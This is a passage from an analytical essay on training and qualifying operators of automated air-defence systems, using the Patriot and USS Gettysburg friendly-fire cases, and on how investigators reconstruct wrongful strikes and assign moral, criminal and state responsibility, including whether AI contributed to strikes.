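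The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up about a colleague's mistake until someone corrects it. The summary does not mention the equipment, so the causes look more purely human than they were. With a working IFF system, the jets would probably have appeared as friendly. TWZ reports that the Navy found the IFF problem on other ships too and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults after the incident.

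Even with these faults, sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, the investigators wrote in a passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also wrote that the group had trained and been certified in forceful backup. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, read the findings as showing that the watch team was not adequately trained or proficient. Both accounts can be true if the certification covered much less than the job required, as the Patriot drills did.

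The case also gives reason to doubt that a bigger team will catch the machine's mistakes. *Gettysburg* had the kind of combat information centre that the Army had copied for Patriot. Its sailors could have questioned the label, but those on watch did not know about the IFF fault and did not challenge the captain effectively. Telling them about the fault at the change of watch might have helped more than adding another operator.

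### A training sequence

Training should begin with the system in its current software version, including its known faults. Trainees can study recorded engagements, predict how the system will label each track, and check whether they were right. An oral examination is a good way to finish this stage, because trainees can memorise which buttons to press without understanding what the system does.

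Trainees then move on to ambiguous cases, such as a friendly aircraft that doesn't answer the IFF query and descends on an unusual route. The instructor should make the cases harder as the trainee improves, and should accept "unknown" as an answer when the evidence supports nothing better. The machine must be right in many of these cases. If it is wrong in half of them, trainees may learn to reject its advice and later block justified shots. Once trainees can recognise the machine's errors, the exercises should return to a realistic error rate so that trainees also learn how rare those errors are.

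Unannounced failures train operators to notice errors when they don't know there is one to find. During a long exercise on a console that cannot fire, the instructor might freeze the identification friend or foe (IFF) data without an alarm, or feed in a false track from a second radar. Some failures should follow a long quiet spell, and they should take new forms, because crews soon learn to recognise those they have seen before.

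The whole crew then needs to practise together with the headquarters and air controllers it will depend on. One exercise could reproduce the *Gettysburg*'s change of watch. The departing team knows about an equipment fault, and the instructor checks whether the arriving team learns of it and changes how it judges tracks. In another, the commander deliberately orders an attack on a friendly aircraft, and the crew passes only if someone stops the attack. The instructor should mix in real threats and correct orders, because a crew that argues about every shot will be too slow against a missile.

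Operators should get feedback immediately after an exercise, while they remember what they thought. A pass or fail alone teaches them little. Replaying the screen and radio traffic lets each person say what they believed at a given moment and why. The instructor should show what was visible at the time before revealing the track's true identity, because an error looks obvious once everyone knows the answer.

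Finally, operators have to requalify. A fixed yearly date is easy to administer, but skill may fade sooner. A unit can retest some operators after one month, others after three and others after six, then set the interval so that operators requalify before their performance is likely to fall below the standard. Operators should also requalify after a long absence, a move to an area with different traffic, or a software change that affects their decisions.

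### How many trials are enough

Qualification needs a standard that an operator can fail. One possible standard is judging 59 varied cases without an error, based on the same arithmetic as the 60 planted failures for drone operators. An operator with a true error rate of 5% or more would have at most a 4.8% chance of passing (0.95^59). A pass therefore supports an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, provided that the cases are independent and represent real use.

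Good operators often fail this test too. Someone who errs in 1 of every 100 cases on average has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59. Allowing an error or two over a larger number of cases is fairer, and the tests in the rows below are almost equally good at screening out an operator with a 5% error rate.

| Cases | Errors allowed | Chance that an operator with a 1% error rate passes |
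|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

At ten minutes per case, these tests take about 10, 16 and 21 hours. A unit could spread them over several weeks, but it has to set the pass rule beforehand. An operator with a 5% error rate has a 22% chance of passing the 59-case test at least once in five attempts, so anyone who fails should get more training and then be tested on new cases.

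The test needs both friendly and hostile tracks, because an operator who never fires would pass a test with only friendly ones. To show an error rate below 5% on each kind, an operator must judge 59 friendly and 59 hostile tracks without a mistake.

A test made up of fifty-nine versions of the same descending aircraft mostly measures whether the operator has learned that one case. The test should vary the type of target, the traffic, the equipment faults and the time on watch, and use cases the operator has not seen. A commander who wants to approve a crew must test the whole crew, because individually qualified people may still fail to pass on a warning.

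A 5% error rate, even if validly measured, is a modest standard. An operator with that rate who judges 20 doubtful friendly tracks has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, an operator would have to judge 299 cases without an error. Few units could give every operator that many cases, but units can pool results from many crews to judge the training programme as a whole. Individual tests are still necessary because the pooled figure can't be used to identify weak crews.

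### Longer courses and wartime shortages

Course lengths vary widely with the job. Ukrainian schools usually teach people to fly first-person-view drones in a matter of weeks, and the US Army opened a three-week course on attack drones at Fort Rucker, Alabama, in August 2025. A short course can work for these pilots because they keep learning afterwards from video that often shows within minutes whether an attack succeeded. Air-defence operators may never see a real engagement, so they have to get more of that experience before starting work.

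War can shorten Patriot training. The US Army's course for Patriot fire-control operators takes about 20 weeks after basic training. In early 2023 the Army taught 65 Ukrainian soldiers, who already had air-defence experience, to use and maintain the system in about ten weeks. That May the Pentagon confirmed that Ukraine had used Patriot to shoot down a Kinzhal, a fast Russian missile. This is good evidence that a short course can prepare experienced soldiers to defend a city, but shooting down a missile does not show how well a crew recognises friendly aircraft.

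In December 2025 the US Army announced 49B, a specialist field for officers in artificial intelligence and machine learning. These officers may help units understand and maintain their systems, but the person on watch still has to recognise an error. General AI education does not replace practice on the actual weapon, and the West Point study could not show that training explained the cadets' better results. After the *Gettysburg* incident, the Navy started 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. The number of initiatives is little evidence of their effect, which the Navy could measure by repeating exercises with a hidden IFF fault.

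Longer training takes people away from units that need them. Breaking Defense reports that the Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea when it released the investigation. If a school with 100 places lengthens its course from 20 to 30 weeks, it produces about 173 graduates a year instead of 260. In a war, having 87 fewer graduates a year might leave batteries without crews.

Keeping operators in their jobs longer could make room for extra training. A force that always needs 100 operators must train about 67 replacements a year if each stays for 18 months. If they stayed for three years, it would need only about 33, and could double the length of the course without adding places at the school. The operators would also gain the experience that Hawley considers essential. However, soldiers might miss other postings that lead to promotion, or tire of watching a screen and leave the service.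 The Army could reduce these risks with extra pay and a career path that rewards staying in the job.

Frequent software changes mean that a crew can qualify on one version and fight with another. Holding back every update until all crews have retrained would be dangerous when the update repairs something like *Gettysburg*'s IFF fault. A repair that leaves the operator's work unchanged can go out at once with a short notice. When an update changes labels, control modes or alarm thresholds, the developer should run recorded traffic through both versions and give crews the cases that come out differently, so they can practise on those instead of repeating the whole course.

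A commander will sometimes have to use an unqualified crew because the alternative is no defence at all. Hawley warns that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. The commander should therefore set its limits as if nobody were supervising it. In mixed traffic, the battery should hold fire until a qualified crew elsewhere has checked the track. In case a missile is coming and no qualified crew can check the track in time, the commander has to decide beforehand whether to accept the risk to friendly aircraft from firing or the risk to people on the ground from holding fire.

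## Finding the cause of a wrongful strike and who answers for it

If a battery with an unqualified crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, an inquiry should examine the commander's decision to use that crew as well as what the crew did. Investigators have to find out why the battery fired before anyone can fairly decide who should answer for it. A crew that ignored a warning deserves different treatment from one whose screen never displayed it, and only records made at the time can reliably show which happened.

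### Establishing which weapon fired

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. All six aircrew ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences. That wording suggests a missile battery on the ground, but it could also include a fighter defending Kuwait's airspace.

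The Wall Street Journal soon reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that the magazine's own sources suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* noted that damage to one of the F-15Es was consistent with an air-to-air attack, but could not confirm the Journal's report. Janes, a defence publisher, said the claim that one fighter shot down all three was uncorroborated.

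Two days after the Journal's report, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) mentioned it but described a "general consensus" that a Patriot was to blame. The article used the incident to warn about AI, while conceding that the cause might never become public. There is better evidence that a fighter was responsible, though it comes from unnamed people and early reports. Neither government appears to have published findings on the cause. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that Congressional Research Service data count the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, but that classification does not show who fired.

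Investigators of a Patriot shooting would examine the control mode and the target profile, but if a fighter pilot fired, they would need the cockpit recordings and the ground controllers' instructions. If Kuwait restricted its Patriots because commentators blamed them, but a pilot was responsible, it would weaken its missile defence without removing the cause of the accident. Counting the missiles left in each launcher and under each fighter's wings would be a quick way to avoid this mistake.

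### Records for each step

Once investigators know which weapon fired, they can reconstruct the decision. The table lists what they need to do this for an air-defence shot or a strike on a building.

| What to reconstruct | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Data available | Sensor data, IFF replies, flight plans, dated database entries and images, and the condition of each data link |
| Display | Screen recordings, filters, alarm thresholds and the control mode |
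| Recommendation | The exact output, its sources, the software version and the target profile |
| Time allowed | Times of detection, alert, decision and launch, from synchronised clocks |
| Operator's action | Button presses, radio and chat recordings, and interviews soon afterwards |
| Design choices | Test results, known faults and the reasons for accepting them |
| Staffing and training | Watch rosters, handover notes, qualifications and exercise results |

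Investigators need separate records of what data the force held and what the operator's display showed, because information can exist somewhere in the force without reaching the person who decides. Recordings also correct people's memories. The crew of the *Vincennes* remembered the airliner descending, but the readings stored by the ship's Aegis system showed it climbing.

Small clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the radio recorder stamps a warning at 10:00:05 and the console stamps the launch at 10:00:09, so the crew seems to have ignored the warning. If the recorder's clock is six seconds behind the console's, the warning came two seconds after the launch.

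Investigators need a record of what the software produced at the time of the strike. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so running it again does not show what the officer read. For a program with fixed rules, investigators can replay the original data and change one thing. If a narrower target profile would have stopped the system from labelling the Tornado as a missile, the broad profile was a cause. The failed IFF was also a cause if a correct reply would have prevented the shot. Several causes can each be necessary, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of an accident was human error.

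The unit under investigation should not hold the only copy of these records. The force also has to keep them for years, because an allegation may come long after a strike. Keeping them that long creates a security risk, since an archive of what the force's sensors can detect would be very useful to an enemy.

### The Patriot reprimand

After the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, the Army's board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director at battalion headquarters receive a general officer reprimand, a formal rebuke that can damage a career. According to Hawley, the board faulted the director for not terminating the engagement, concluding that he had enough evidence to do so after the missile was launched.

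Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in 1975 by giving people descriptions of historical events and telling only some of them how the events ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore it.

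Hawley also argues that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Their commanders encouraged it, and many people in the Army shared a mistaken belief in the system's reliability. This is a strong argument against blaming the director alone, but it does not show that the board was wrong about the evidence. Whether it was wrong depends on what a competent director would have noticed in the seconds between launch and impact. If the interceptor flew for 20 seconds, the director had 20 seconds to realise that a missile had left, doubt the track, order an abort and have the battery carry it out.

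Investigators can test this with what aviation safety specialists call a "substitution test", used to judge whether a comparable person in the same position would have done the same. The Army could have shown other qualified directors the recorded engagement without revealing the outcome, and mixed in recordings of real missiles so that they did not expect an error. If most of them also let the missile fly, the main fault lies in training or design. The test needs enough people, though. Even if 12 out of 12 let it fly, the true share who would do so could be as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level.

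The board considered wider causes and criticised the Army's training. But a reprimand for the director would still not have held accountable the people who accepted known classification errors. Hawley told the officer who led the inquiry that research supported its conclusions, and gave that officer a copy of his own 1992 paper. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team later told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

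### Whether anyone is responsible

Some philosophers argue that blaming anyone for what more autonomous machines do would be unfair. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The maker of an ordinary machine usually can, but a learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its maker and operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

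Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed. The programmers did not make the choice, and may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly. The commander ordered the mission but did not control that choice either. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

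Neither argument fits the Patriot of 2003 well, because people had written its fixed target profiles and tests had revealed their faults. Sparrow was concerned with machines that make their own choices, and he accepted that officers remain responsible for simpler weapons that sometimes miss. The arguments apply better to a drone that learns to recognise targets and attacks after losing its radio link.

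Defenders of human responsibility reply that, even for that drone, a commander does not need to predict the particular mistake to be responsible for it. A commander who knows a classifier's error rate can estimate how many friendly aircraft it will mislabel, without knowing which ones. The commander can therefore answer for the decision to use the system anyway. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke made the related argument that developers and commanders share responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions because they build it, limit it and choose how to use it.

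The reply is weakest when nobody could have known the error rate, for instance because the enemy used a new kind of decoy that would surprise even a commander who had tested the weapon carefully. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that what matters then is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments must regulate its design. On their view, a death that is nobody's fault does not by itself make the weapon wrong. People already accept that some accidents have no culprit, though a bereaved family may find this unsatisfying.

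Sharing responsibility also creates a practical problem, because when many people each contributed a little, each can blame the others. Armed forces can prevent this by naming in advance who must approve the target profile, the control mode and the crew's qualification.

### Operators who absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that institutions blame the wrong person. She compared operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human, the operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

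One of Elish's cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the control-room light indicated whether the valve had power, not whether it had closed. The operators misread the situation, and early explanations blamed them heavily. Elish based her argument on a few detailed histories, which show how such blame arises but not how often.

The Patriot cases are mixed evidence for her argument. The recommended reprimand of the director fits it, but American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. The Navy's summary of the *Gettysburg* shooting fits better, because it faulted the people and left out the equipment. Hawley supports her premise from experience, writing that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system.

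An operator can be at fault even in a badly designed system. If an officer fired on a track that a clear voice report had identified as friendly, poor displays would not excuse the shot. Inquiries that never blame anyone also remove a reason to take care. The fairest test is how much real control the person had, including whether they had the time, information and permission to act differently.

### Moral blame, criminal liability and state responsibility

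Moral blame depends on what people knew or should have known, and on what they could have done. Several people can be to blame at once, including some who broke no law. A manager who cuts a test to meet a deadline may deserve more blame than the soldier who later trusts the system.

Criminal liability is narrower. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness. An officer who honestly and reasonably mistook a school for a barracks would normally not be guilty under either standard. The United States has not joined the court, but its own military law can punish negligence as dereliction of duty.

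In October 2015, an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that the attack was unintentional and therefore not a war crime.

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. This rule fits machines poorly, because a battery that misclassifies a track has not committed a crime. A prosecutor would have to base the case on the commander's own conduct, such as using a weapon near a town while knowing that it could not distinguish civilians from combatants.

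State responsibility does not require a guilty individual. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation when they violate the rules of land warfare. This avoids the responsibility gap Matthias described, because the state is responsible whether the error came from an officer or from software. Someone still has to show that the state broke a rule, and an honest mistake made after taking every feasible precaution may not be a violation.

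States sometimes pay compensation without accepting responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, but did not admit legal liability. Such a payment helps the families, but it does not explain the accident or prevent another.

### The inspector general's review

In May 2026 the Pentagon's internal watchdog published an evaluation of the Pentagon's work to prevent and investigate civilian harm (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The Pentagon had adopted a plan in 2022 with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 it had mostly or partly completed every objective, but it then reversed some of this progress and had fully met none of the objectives by the deadline.

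In February 2025, officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the programme. The defense secretary announced no decision, but commands lost or reassigned specialist staff and the Army stopped funding a shared database of civilian-harm incidents. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. The programme already had problems before the proposal. The steering committee did not assign offices to lead each action until December 2024, and user tests had found the database unusable.

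According to the detailed findings, the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, had set no minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. It had also not standardised how certain intelligence must be before a commander treats a target as positively identified. Without that standard, two investigators could examine the same strike and disagree about whether the commander had been careless.

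The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. He replied that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports this work, still had full-time staff. The Joint Staff disputed several findings, but the inspector general wrote that it had supplied no further evidence. Just Security reports concerns about the inspector general's political independence after the previous one was dismissed. The centre's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the evaluation was a "whitewash" because it played down the damage.

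*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025. Officials told Turse that those who remained could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre was also developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Such a tool might sort reports faster, but someone would still have to check its output and collect evidence it does not have.

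The evaluation ended in September 2025, before the war with Iran, so it is not evidence of what went wrong at Minab. The Intercept also reports that on the day the evaluation came out, the American commander of that war said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. A working database would have helped staff compare such reports, but they would still have needed images, weapons records and witnesses.

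The Pentagon may restore part of the civilian-protection programme after criticism, according to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

### Whether AI contributed to a strike

In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. A senior American official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and The Independent investigated the case together and concluded that he might be the first civilian the United States had acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike.

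Central Command replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike had used AI-assisted targeting, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. A spokesperson told Airwars more generally that the military could not tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. The official's earlier remark may have described the wider operation, so the evidence does not show that AI caused the death. But without a record of whether AI was used, the military cannot rule that out or tell the software's developers whether there is a fault to correct.

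Newer systems may keep better records, but the public evidence does not settle this. Bloomberg's sources blamed the Minab strike on over-reliance on AI, while Semafor's blamed people. A good record could probably resolve that dispute. For every target, the record should show whether software proposed it, moved it up a list or only displayed it, and who checked it afterwards. A single box marked "AI used" would not be enough, because it might soon apply to almost every strike, including those where the software only drew a map.

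### What designers and trainers need from a review

A designer needs a recorded case that the new software must handle correctly, because an instruction like "improve classification" is too vague to test. The designer also needs a wider set of cases to show what else the change affects. Suppose a narrower target profile would have spared the friendly aircraft, but replaying 200 real missile tracks shows that it misses three of them. The designer can then look for a better fix or ask a commander which risk to accept.

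Trainers need the same recording with the outcome removed, so that trainees face the uncertainty the original crew faced. Trainers also need to know what that crew believed and why. Operators are more likely to explain this honestly if their words cannot be used to punish them. After an aircraft accident, one US Air Force board takes confidential statements to prevent a repeat, and another gathers evidence for public release and possible legal action. This separation can frustrate bereaved families, who may never see the confidential findings.

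Near misses deserve the same investigation as wrongful strikes. If one false label in ten leads to a shot, the other nine do no damage but provide much the same information. A recorded review of Patriot's reported close calls in 1991 might have given Hawley's warnings more weight.

Each recommendation needs a named person responsible for it, a deadline and a test of whether the change worked. After the *Gettysburg* shooting, for example, the test could be an exercise with a hidden fault in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. If crews still fail the test, the review should reopen, even if every sailor has completed the new course.
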